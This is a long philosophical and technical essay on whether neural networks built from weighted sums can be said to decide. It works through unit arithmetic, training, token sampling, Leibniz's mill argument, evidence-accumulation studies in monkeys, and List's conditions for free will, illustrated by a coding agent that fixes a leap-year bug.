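# Can a neural network decide, if it is built from simple weighted operations?

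## What a neural network computes and what it means to decide

An artificial neural network is a computer program that multiplies numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the results on to further steps of the same kind. Such programs sort images, produce text and steer cars. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a network can decide anything or only calculate. The disagreement is partly about machines, partly about what happens in a person who makes a choice, and partly about who is responsible when a machine's output hurts someone.

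Suppose a neural network controls a car's emergency brake. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, the network's output rises above a set level, and the car brakes. Did the network decide to brake? Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write of driverless vehicles making "split-second decisions" when there is no time to consult a human. A sceptic can accept every fact about the car and still object to the word "decisions", arguing that the program calculated a number and a circuit closed. Doing the arithmetic once by hand helps show what the two sides disagree about.

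### One unit and one training step

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, a single artificial neuron. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the word "neural" survives only for historical reasons. It comes from a simplified 1943 model of the brain cell, and today's networks no longer draw on biology.

Suppose that a single unit runs the brake. It has two inputs, 0.9 for the nearness of the obstacle and 0.6 for the speed of the car, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight on nearness is 2.0 and the weight on speed is 1.0. The unit also has a bias, a fixed number that it adds whatever the inputs are, here −1.5. The weighted sum is then

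(2.0 × 0.9) + (1.0 × 0.6) − 1.5 = 0.9.

The unit then applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to this sum, which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For z = 0.9, the result is 0.71. The car brakes if the carmaker has set the brake to engage above 0.5, but not if the threshold is 0.8.

The weights come from training. Suppose the training data contain exactly this situation, with 1 ("brake") as the right output. The unit gave 0.71, so its error (output minus target) is −0.29. A standard measure of how wrong the output is, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the unit gave to the right answer, so the loss here is 0.34. The slope for each weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For this unit, it equals the error times the input that the weight multiplies, and the slope for the bias is the error itself. Gradient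 descent, the usual training method, multiplies each slope by a step size (the learning rate) and subtracts the result from the weight or bias. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on nearness becomes 2.0 + 0.29 × 0.9, or about 2.26, the weight on speed becomes about 1.17, and the bias becomes about −1.21. The same inputs now give a weighted sum of about 1.53 and an output of 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20. With a braking threshold of 0.8, the car would not have braked before this update, but now it does.

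People supplied the example, the target, the learning rate and the update rule, and the new weights followed from those. Nobody wrote 2.26 into the car by hand. The engineers picked the target that led the car to brake at these readings, though they did not write an instruction to do so.

Real networks repeat this step an enormous number of times with far more weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model mentioned by Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion trained numbers and learned from over 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that such models split text into. The weights usually stay fixed after training. The input varies from one use to the next, and so do the activations, the numbers that the units produce as they process it.

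### Why layers need a non-linear function

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If the units only took weighted sums, the extra layers would be unnecessary. For example, suppose one layer turns x into 2x + 1 and the next turns its input y into 3y − 2. Together they turn x into 3(2x + 1) − 2, or 6x + 1, which a single layer could compute. *CMU DLSys Lecture 3*, a set of course notes, gives the general result that any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

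A single weighted sum cannot make some simple decisions. Suppose the car has two obstacle sensors, each giving 0 or 1, and should show a fault warning exactly when they disagree. Let the sum have weights a and b and bias c, and let it trigger the warning when it is above zero. The warning must come on when only one sensor gives 1, so a + c and b + c must both be above zero, and so must their total, a + b + 2c. The warning must stay off when both sensors give 0 or both give 1, so neither c nor a + b + c can be above zero. Their total is also a + b + 2c, which therefore cannot be above zero. This contradiction means that no choice of weights and bias works.

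Two units with a non-linear function can detect whether two sensors, each reading 0 or 1, disagree. One unit subtracts the second reading from the first, and the other subtracts the first from the second. Each then applies the non-linear function, which replaces a negative result with zero. Their outputs add up to 1 when the sensors disagree and to 0 when they agree. The non-linear function lets the effect of one input depend on the value of another, and engineers stack many such layers to build networks whose outputs depend on complicated combinations of inputs.

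### From scores to words, and from words to actions

A large language model is a big network of this kind that takes in a text and gives a score to every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The lorry ahead has stopped, so the car should", and only three continuations are possible: "brake" with a score of 2, "slow" with 1 and "swerve" with 0. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.11. The probabilities are about 0.67 for "brake", 0.24 for "slow" and 0.09 for "swerve".

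A further step has to pick one token. The simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this rule is deterministic, so the same model always continues the same text in the same way, and that the resulting prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore use sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. In a hundred draws from the example, "brake" would come up about 67 times and "swerve" about nine. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "brake" to 0.87 and cuts that of "swerve" to 0.02.

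Sampling adds variety from outside the network's own arithmetic. The network computes the same three probabilities each time, and a random number determines which token is drawn. The drawn token then joins the text, which goes through the network again in full, so an early "swerve" changes every later score. Jurafsky and Martin write that the model "selects" a word at the draw, though some philosophers would deny that a random draw is any kind of choice.

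So far the output is only text. To make an agent, engineers connect the model to other programs. When the model produces certain strings, such as a search command with a query, a program runs and its result is added to the text for the next pass. In one widely used design, ReAct, the model cycles through a passage of reasoning, an action and an observation. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a run in which the task was to name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that can control the program the remote was designed for. The first search found the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" then found no page with that exact title and returned a list of similar titles. The model then searched for "Front Row (software)" and found the answer, the function keys of a keyboard, on that page.

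At each step the network was still computing probabilities for the next token. The only change was that its outputs could now include commands. But the loop makes a practical difference. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a plain language model as having no efficacy, because a human has to read the text and act on it before anything happens. An agent can place an order or delete a file without a human doing that. People still set most of the final goals, as Chai and Railton point out, and the system works out the steps to reach them.

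### Three senses of "decide"

"Deciding" can mean at least three things, each requiring more of a system than the one before. It helps to start with the least demanding because, as Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency*, philosophers who begin with human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of anything simpler.

Selecting is the weakest sense of deciding. A process selects when it ends in one of several possible outputs, meaning that the same mechanism could have produced a different output given another input or another random draw. A shopper who takes one tin of soup from a row of identical tins selects, but water running through a pipe with one outlet doesn't, because it has only one way to go. Many machines select in this sense, including the motion-sensitive light switch that Chai and Railton use as an example of something with hardly any agency.

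A system chooses for reasons only if its selection comes from states of the system that represent its options and goals. A driver chooses for a reason when he sees a child step off the kerb, realises that braking will spare her and swerving will not, and brakes because of that. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the kick is not chosen for a reason, because nothing in the reflex represents an alternative to kicking or a goal that the kick serves.

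Dung distinguishes habitual control from goal-directed control. A habitual system has learned which actions tend to go well in which situations, and it produces them without representing the outcomes that make them worthwhile. A goal-directed system represents how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and it takes the action with the highest expected value. The one-unit brake is at best habitual, because it goes from "near and fast" to "brake" without representing what a collision is or what would happen if it didn't brake. A car that simulated braking and swerving, scored the two results and acted on the better score would be goal-directed.

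Whether even that car would act for reasons is debatable. Dung reports the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that some learning systems do, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions and act on those facts. Dung replies that philosophers have usually also required a system to have beliefs of its own and, arguably, to be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Butlin's standard is close to choosing for reasons as defined here, while the requirements Dung adds are closer to the most demanding sense of deciding.

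An answerable choice is one made for reasons that the system can treat as its own and be held to account for. A surgeon makes one by recommending an operation, explaining why, listening to the patient's objection and later admitting that the advice was wrong. An eighteen-month-old who pushes away a cracker to get at a biscuit does not. The toddler acts on a clear preference, but nobody asks the child to justify it. In a talk summarised in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel describes how ordinary social life depends on treating other people as capable of explanation, apology and accountability, which is the attitude that fits the surgeon.

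Much of the dispute about whether machines decide depends on which of these senses a speaker has in mind. An engineer who says the network decided to brake may mean only that it selected braking, which the one-unit brake also does once somebody has set the level at which it engages. A philosopher who denies that the network decided may mean that no one can hold the car accountable, and both can be right. Even a careful definition can cover more than one sense. Chai and Railton define decision-making as the capacity to select and initiate behaviour by relative expected value "or other criteria", and that last phrase includes systems that represent no values at all. Agreeing on definitions will not settle every dispute, because people who agree on what choosing for reasons means still disagree about whether anything inside a network represents an option or a goal.

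That disagreement concerns intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not doing something on purpose. The 0.9 in the braking example is about a lorry at least in the sense that engineers connected that input to a sensor and read it that way. Philosophers call intentionality derived if it depends on an interpreter in this way, and intrinsic if it doesn't. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, trace the modern debate to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that only minds have intentionality. They see no broadly acceptable theory of it in sight.

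A separate objection is that a model that always picks the most probable token could not have produced anything else from the same text. Some people think this determinism alone rules out choice. Compatibilists, who think free choice is possible even if earlier events determine every later one, would need a different reason to deny that networks choose.

### The main positions

According to the argument from simple parts, a network cannot decide because it performs only simple arithmetic operations. Critics reply that brains have simple parts too, and that deciding is something a whole system does. Other sceptics object on grounds of meaning rather than arithmetic. In another talk that Facal summarises, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that current language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran, who spoke at the same symposium,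 argues that they lack a stake in the outcome, since a genuine agent keeps itself going, as living things do, and some results matter to it.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a more practical test, under which a system has free will if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. Others think this test is too easy to pass and ask whether some state inside the network makes the difference between one action and another. Lawyers can leave much of this open. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, treat AI systems as agents without legal personality, whose conduct can be attributed to identifiable human principals under existing legal doctrines.

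## Whether simple operations rule out deciding

The argument from simple parts is older than computers. In section 17 of *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that thinks, senses and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that push one another, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must lie in a "simple substance", something without parts, and not in the machine (Lodge 2014).

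Scholars disagree about how Leibniz reached that conclusion. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, mentions several readings. On one, shapes and motions are the wrong kind of thing to explain a perception. On another, the problem is that a person who sees and hears at the same time is one subject, whereas a machine is many parts. Neither reading depends on the machine following a fixed course, and Leibniz thought that people follow one too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that in his system a foot moves when its owner decides to move it because that motion has been in the foot's programme from the beginning, in step with the soul.

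### The argument and its best case

Applied to neural networks and to deciding, the argument runs as follows.

1. A neural network consists only of simple arithmetical operations, namely weighted sums and simple non-linear functions.
2. No operation of that kind decides anything.
3. Something that consists only of parts that do not decide cannot itself decide.
4. Therefore, a neural network cannot decide.

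The first premise is roughly true. Language models also multiply some activations by each other, but that is still arithmetic. The second is false if "decide" only means selecting, because even the one-unit brake selects. If it means choosing for reasons, the premise is hard to dispute, because neither multiplying 2.0 by 0.9 nor replacing a negative number with zero represents braking as one option and swerving as another.

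The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and there is a fair case for it. A person could in principle do a language model's calculation by hand. At one multiplication every ten seconds, going once through the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 130,000 years, and every line on the paper would be a product, a sum or something equally simple. Adding more lines of the same kind does not seem to turn arithmetic into something else. The written calculation would also be complete. One can always suspect that a brain has an ingredient nobody has discovered yet, but a network's weights and input fix the score of every token, so there seems to be nothing left for a decision to determine.

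Present-day critics usually add further reasons. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that acting, as opposed to mere behaviour, requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems don't meet these conditions because people set their goals and because the systems behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in on purpose. Rehak also worries that talk of machines deciding draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and use them.

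Much of this argument does not depend on the operations being simple. A machine with complicated parts could still get its goals from outside and run deterministically, so if those facts rule out deciding, they do so whether or not the machine is built from weighted sums. The claim about representation is closer to Leibniz's argument. Rehak describes AI systems as complex but purely formal processes and denies that they have the internal states that lying or manipulating would require. But researchers can investigate whether a particular network represents its situation, and calling its processes formal does not settle the question in advance.

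### Parts, wholes and levels of description

The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole must lack a property because each of its parts lacks it. It is a fallacy because the inference works for some properties but not for others. If no part of a machine contains steel, the machine contains none either. But in the car's fault warning, two units together can detect that the two obstacle sensors disagree, although no single weighted sum can. This network is a counterexample to the general principle behind the third premise, so that principle is false. Deciding might still be a property that a whole has only if some part has it, but that needs a separate argument.

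*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same criticism with a different example. Computers store pictures as ones and zeros, but that doesn't mean every picture must be of something numerical. Likewise, a brain runs on chemicals such as norepinephrine but can think about things other than chemistry. The example shows that what a system is about need not resemble what it is built from. It doesn't show that a network is about anything without someone to interpret it, because a picture file shows something only to a person who opens it.

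Leibniz could also reply that he never committed this fallacy. No single gear in a real mill grinds flour, but a visitor who studies the gears and stones can work out that the mill does. He claimed that studying how parts push one another could never explain a perception in this way. This claim about explanation is strongest for conscious experience. It is weaker for choosing for reasons, because a visitor who knew which quantities to compare could at least look among the gears for states that represent options and goals.

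In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a related mistake, the Redescription Fallacy. It is the argument that a system cannot have some mental capacity simply because its workings can also be described in plainer terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. They point out that a piano can produce harmony even though it consists of hammers striking strings, and a brain can think even though it consists of firing neurons. A low-level description would support the critic's conclusion if the critic could show that a system fitting that description is unable to carry out the process in question. The sensor example contains such a proof for a single weighted sum, but nobody has given one showing that large networks cannot decide.

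"Multiplying matrices", which means computing a large batch of weighted sums together, is already a fairly high-level description. An online essay, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, points out that one could equally insist that a computer is only changing voltages in transistors. A critic who accepts the step from voltages to matrices needs a reason to refuse the step from matrices to deciding. The essay also proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really" doing. Commenters raised a good objection to this. A program that prints a scream whenever someone presses a button gives the same output as a person in pain, yet it still makes sense to say that the program only prints text. Choosing for reasons depends on what happens between input and output, which the proposal ignores.

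### "Just predicting the next token"

People who say that a language model is "just" doing something most often say that it is just predicting the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why these critics stop there, since a more hard-nosed critic would say that the model only crunches numbers and has nothing to do with words. They answer that predicting tokens is the model's function because engineers adjusted its weights to make it good at that. By the same reasoning, the model acquires more functions after the initial training, when developers adjust the weights again so that it answers questions, gives advice and makes jokes to people's satisfaction.

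They liken language models to Play-Doh, because developers have optimised the models for their new uses. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is a water displacer that many people use as a lubricant. In their view it remains a water displacer, because the company does not seem to have reworked the basic product for lubricating.

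This establishes what a model is for, but not that it does anything for reasons, since a corkscrew also has a function. The paper's other argument, about explanation, is more relevant to the question. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict the next token, so prediction cannot explain why the first can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor answers about how to whisk an egg. Explaining that requires describing what each model has learned about how words and sentences relate to each other. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just prediction" view with the attempt in biology to explain evolution entirely in terms of genes. Genes do get copied, but biologists also need to describe the organisms that carry them, because the organisms are what interact with the environment and live or die.

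A critic can answer that the two models also differ in their weights, and that the weights explain everything. In a sense they do, but nobody could tell from a printout of several billion numbers which questions the baseball model will get right, whereas they could tell from a description of what it has learned. Whether what a network has learned ever includes options and goals is a separate question, and adding or removing the word "just" doesn't settle it.

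### Failures and origins as grounds for doubt

Some sceptical arguments are stronger than simply pointing out that a network does arithmetic. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two strategies for debunking the idea that language models have mental states.

The robustness strategy tests whether a model has an ability by looking at where it fails. If the model really had the ability, it should succeed at every sort of task for which that ability is enough, so failures at some of these tasks make the ability a worse explanation of its successes at others. The standard example is the Sally-Anne test, a story in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. To say where the owner will look, one has to keep track of her false belief. Critics found that language models that passed such tests could fail when small details of the story changed,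 and took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept the method but urge caution about single failures. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", likely because a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as individual letters. That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's, but this doesn't show that they cannot reason. It is also unclear how far a model's performance can differ from the human pattern before the model counts as lacking an ability, rather than having a different form of it.

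The strategy seems a good one for judging whether a network decides. If a system appears to pick an option because it is cheaper, but picks the more expensive one when someone rewords the question, we have reason to doubt that it ever chose on price. But the evidence here is the pattern of success and failure, not the operations, since reliable and unreliable networks both consist of weighted sums.

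The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, is to explain the behaviour by what produces it, either the training ("it only learned to predict text") or the mechanism ("it's just doing matrix multiplication"), and to conclude that there is no need to bring in beliefs or reasons. They reply that this works only if accepting the debunking explanation means giving up the mental one, and if the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

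It is difficult to show that explaining a network's output by its operations rules out explaining it by reasons. A neurologist can explain why a woman's arm went up by describing her nerve cells, and she can explain it by saying that she wanted to ask a question. Most people accept both explanations. A sceptic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasons must either say the same about nerve cells or explain why the two cases differ. Training a model to predict the next word does not obviously rule out reasoning either. A model might have to continue the text "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and getting the next word right is a small exercise in logic. The training objective leaves open whether a model learns logic from such examples.

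Sceptics argue that the simpler explanation is better, so there is no reason to assume beliefs if the arithmetic is enough. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that "it multiplies matrices" fits any output and so predicts none, whereas "it keeps track of what other people believe" predicts success on a range of new tasks. This answer is a little unfair, because the complete list of weights, together with the input, gives the exact score of every token, which no description of beliefs can do. The criticism does apply to the general remark that the network multiplies matrices, which is what usually comes up in arguments.

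The debunkers may well be right in some cases. When a model describes having feelings, the many human descriptions of feelings in its training data are probably enough to explain its words. Grzankowski and colleagues, who oppose debunking, grant this. They limit their defence to mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires, and say that rational deliberation and moral agency, like consciousness, may require much more. Their defence therefore offers little support for the idea that a language model makes choices it is answerable for.

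Refuting the argument from simple parts does not show that any network decides. A payroll program also consists of simple arithmetic, and nobody thinks it has reasons for the salaries it prints. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses like an adult because a large team has stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, because it only looks up replies. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis "this model is only a Blockhead" and asking what evidence would refute it. They think good test results alone cannot refute it, and that researchers also need to examine the representations and computations inside the trained network.

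### Monkeys that add up evidence

Animals are a test case for the third premise. Their brains are also made of parts that do not decide, yet few people doubt that animals choose. In some tasks, neuroscientists can even write down the sum that an animal's choice depends on.

Zhang, Yin and Yang (2022), in *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex*, trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between a red and a green target. Before each choice, six shapes appeared one after another on a screen, each for a third of a second. The experimenters drew them from a set of six designs, each with its own positive or negative weight, and showed every shape in either red or green. Red shapes carried information only about the red target, and green shapes only about the green one. The monkey then looked at one target and, as a rule, got a large or a small amount of juice. If W is the sum of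 the weights of all the red shapes in the sequence, the probability that the red target would yield the large amount was

10^W / (1 + 10^W).

Suppose the red shapes add up to W = 0.5. Then 10^W is 3.16, and 10^W / (1 + 10^W) is 3.16 / 4.16, or 0.76. This fraction is the braking unit's formula in another form. Dividing its top and bottom by 10^W gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−W)). Because 10 is about e^2.30, that is about 1 / (1 + e^(−2.30W)), which is the logistic function with z = 2.30W. For W = 0.5, z is 1.15, and the logistic function again gives 0.76.

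The formula so far describes the juice rewards. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a logistic function to the monkeys' choices, nearly 100,000 in all. Its input was the influence of the red shapes minus the influence of the green ones. If the red shapes add up to 0.5 and the green shapes to −0.2, the difference is 0.7. On this model, a monkey that had learned the weights perfectly and had no favourite colour would choose red with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.7)), or 0.83. The real monkeys had learned the weights imperfectly. One of them did poorly on the shapes with negative weights, although it still ranked the six designs in roughly the right order.

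The team also recorded from 207 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the cortex that helps to direct the eyes. Their activity reflected the weight of a new shape after about 0.2 seconds. It reflected what the shape meant for the choice between the two targets only after about 0.7 seconds in one monkey and 0.9 in the other, and this later signal built up from shape to shape. Zhang and colleagues infer that LIP works out the evidence and keeps the running total itself, rather than just receiving the total from elsewhere.

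In the usual model of such choices, known as drift-diffusion, noisy pieces of evidence add up until the total reaches a bound, and then the animal acts. Suppose the bound is 1 and the successive pieces are 0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total goes from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, and the animal responds after the fourth piece. If the second piece had been 0.3, the total would have reached 1.2 after the third piece, and the animal would have responded sooner. The model therefore predicts how long a choice takes as well as which option the animal chooses.

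Researchers could long see only the average of this process, because they recorded a few neurons at a time and pooled many trials, which cancelled out the random ups and downs. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once, in eight sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drifted left or right, and looked towards a target on the matching side as soon as they were ready. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activity by a weight and added the results to get one number for every moment of every trial.

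That number rose and fell much as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Among trials with the same motion on the screen, the monkey was more likely to choose left when the number was higher, and it made left choices faster. The link grew stronger as time passed. The value 0.55 seconds after the dots began to move also held much of the predictive information in earlier values, as expected of a running total. Different methods of setting the weights gave very similar results. Even a plain average over the neurons that respond to the left target, about 9 to 21 per cent of the cells in a session, did nearly as well as the whole population.

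If a whole can decide only when one of its parts does, then these monkeys never decided where to look, and people never decide anything. One could accept that and, like Leibniz, place the mind outside the machinery. Most people who deny that networks decide do not want to go that far, so they need to point to some other difference between a monkey and a network.

### Which differences concern simplicity

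One apparent difference is that nobody knows whether the monkey's brain uses the weighted sum. Steinemann and colleagues chose the weights themselves after the recordings, so the brain may not compute this sum. The success of the plain average is indirect evidence that other areas use something similar, because the neurons in that average provide most of LIP's output to the regions that trigger these eye movements.

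A signal can also follow an animal's choices without producing them. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this by using a drug to temporarily silence neurons in LIP and in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion. When the same stimulus was shown repeatedly, the activity of LIP neurons matched the monkey's choice much more closely than that of MT neurons (0.70 against 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 per cent, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

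Later work made LIP look more important. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, on one side of the brain, in four monkeys. All four began to avoid the target on the opposite side. In most sessions this bias gradually faded and was nearly gone by the five-hundredth trial, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other areas took over, and that a region can contribute to a choice without being necessary for it.

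Studies of mice also suggest that deciding is spread across brain regions. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reviews evidence that choices involve a network of regions in the cortex and below it. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of switching off a patch of cortex depended on the mouse's strategy. Inactivation tended to increase a mouse's bias towards one side while it was attending to the evidence, but tended to reduce the bias when it was already favouring one side.

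These results weaken any claim that scientists have traced the monkey's decision to a single sum in one brain region. They do not support the argument from simple parts, because a process spread over many regions still consists of neurons, none of which decides. They also matter for how we study neural networks, because decoding a choice from a system's internal activity does not prove that the activity caused the choice.

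The complexity of neurons, by contrast, does concern simplicity. A pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, does more than a unit because its branches, called dendrites, process inputs in groups before the cell body combines the results. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of one such neuron takes an artificial network of at least two layers. The review also reports experiments suggesting that the dendrites of a single neuron can solve the exclusive-or problem (the problem of the two disagreeing sensors), which no single weighted sum can solve.

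More recent estimates are higher. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues in which a network needed five to eight hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) to imitate one pyramidal neuron. Without the effects of NMDA receptors, which make a dendrite's response strongly non-linear, one layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to imitate in this way than rat neurons. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), much of the complexity in the brain lies inside each cell, whereas in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it arises from how units interact across layers.

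Neurons are more complex than the units in a neural network, so "artificial neuron" is a misleading name for a unit. But this difference doesn't show that a network of units can't decide. In these studies, networks of simple units reproduced a neuron's behaviour with only a few layers, and engineers can always add more. The networks were imitating detailed computer simulations of neurons, not living cells, so they may have missed some of the real complexity. Even so, a neuron is made of molecules, none of which can decide. Anyone who thinks that neurons are complex enough to build something that decides, and that units are not, has to explain how much complexity is enough and why.

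Neurons also keep changing. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of research on dendrites, describes how experience alters what a neuron can compute, over periods from seconds to a lifetime. A language model's weights usually stop changing after training, but that is a difference in how long the system learns, and a network of very simple units could keep learning too.

Finally, a monkey has needs, a body and a life that continues after the session, and it works for juice because it wants juice. The one-unit brake has nothing comparable at stake, and it is doubtful that a language model does. Many people will feel that this is the real difference between the monkey and the networks, and they may be right, but the difference doesn't depend on how simple the parts are. Engineers could make every unit as intricate as a pyramidal neuron without giving the network anything to lose, and an animal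 with much simpler nerve cells than a monkey's would still have to eat. A sceptic who relies on needs is therefore using Barandiaran's point about having a stake in the outcome, rather than Leibniz's argument.

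## The view that a whole system can decide even if its parts cannot

A monkey may be able to decide although none of its neurons can, but a payroll program is also a whole made of parts that decide nothing. The view therefore needs a criterion for which wholes can decide. The most discussed one comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Christian List has developed it into a test for AI.

### Ever simpler workers

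Explanations of the mind sometimes implicitly rely on a little person inside the head who looks at incoming pictures and decides what to do. That person's decisions then need explaining too. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett replied that an explanation can include little people as long as each is less intelligent than the one whose job it helps do.

Avoiding collisions is a fairly clever thing for a car to do, but simpler parts can share the task. One part could find the obstacles, another could predict where each will be in two seconds, and a third could compare braking with swerving. Finding obstacles is still hard, so that part is divided into others that look only for edges or for wheels. Many levels down, a part's job is so simple that a single unit can do it, which leaves no intelligence unexplained.

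Nobody assigns jobs to the parts of a neural network, so researchers have to find out after training whether the work divides neatly. Dennett's division also explains only how stupid parts can together produce clever behaviour, not whether the car decides or merely performs as well as something that decides.

Dennett relied on what he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). In practice, even the designers of the best chess computers could not do either, so the opponent does better to treat the machine as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and to predict the move such a player would make. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and over a wide range has beliefs in the full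 sense. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his remark that one settles whether something is an intentional system "pragmatically", without asking whether it really has beliefs.

In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar proposal, using a thermostat as his example. He said it could believe that the room was too cold, too hot or all right. He knew that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought such talk was clearest for machines whose workings we know and most useful for those whose workings we don't. He later called for more attention to design. *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1988), his notes on Dennett's book, proposes a formal language for stating what a system believes.

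Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it. According to List, they accepted that artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, but were reluctant to grant them free will or mental states, which they seemed to reserve for beings with special internal states. List drops that requirement because he doubts that even human free will needs such states.

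### Three conditions and a coding agent

According to List, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. To illustrate these conditions, suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass without changing the test. The agent is a language model connected to a file editor and a program that runs tests. It reads the code, finds a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and corrects it.

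An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how they should be, or a ranking of such states. The coding agent would need to represent the mistake about 1900 and to represent a passing test as its aim. A sceptic will object that language models contradict themselves when users rephrase a question, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List answers, following Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), that accurate beliefs could be useful for predicting text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that encode places and dates. This is some evidence of belief-like states, but it doesn't show that the models have desires.

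The coding agent has alternative possibilities if it could also have rewritten the test or gone back to the programmer with a question. List thinks that an agent that meets the previous condition also meets this one. To explain an action by an agent's goals is to assume that the agent had options, assessed them in some way, and picked one on that basis. Asking why the coding agent corrected the function instead of changing the test makes sense only if changing the test was an option. List (2024) similarly argues in *Decision theory presupposes free will* that the mathematical theory of choice loses its intended meaning unless the people it describes can really choose between alternatives.

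Causal control requires the agent's beliefs and goals to be difference-making causes of its action. Without the aim of leaving the test alone, the agent would have done something else. With that aim, it would still have corrected the function in similar circumstances, for example if the files had had other names. Whether a goal inside a network meets this standard depends on the network's activations as well as its behaviour.

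How hard List's criterion is to meet depends on the version of the paper. In the first draft, from late 2024, List asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as a choosing agent. By March 2025, List asks only for "good explanatory reasons" and says that the agential view should be better than the alternatives. The final version, published in *Synthese*, keeps the later wording. The change matters for the coding agent because its weights and the text in front of it fix the probability of every token, so strictly speaking nobody has to mention goals. But "it is trying to make the test pass without touching it" is a far shorter explanation, and it also helps the programmer predict what the agent will do in a different project.

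Coding agents mostly wait for instructions, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that such machines act only as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List replies that a system may have free will while it is working but not while it is on standby, just as an animal's agency is dormant during hibernation. He also denies that the computer acquires free will by running the program. In his view, the whole agent chooses, just as we say that a person chooses, not their brain.

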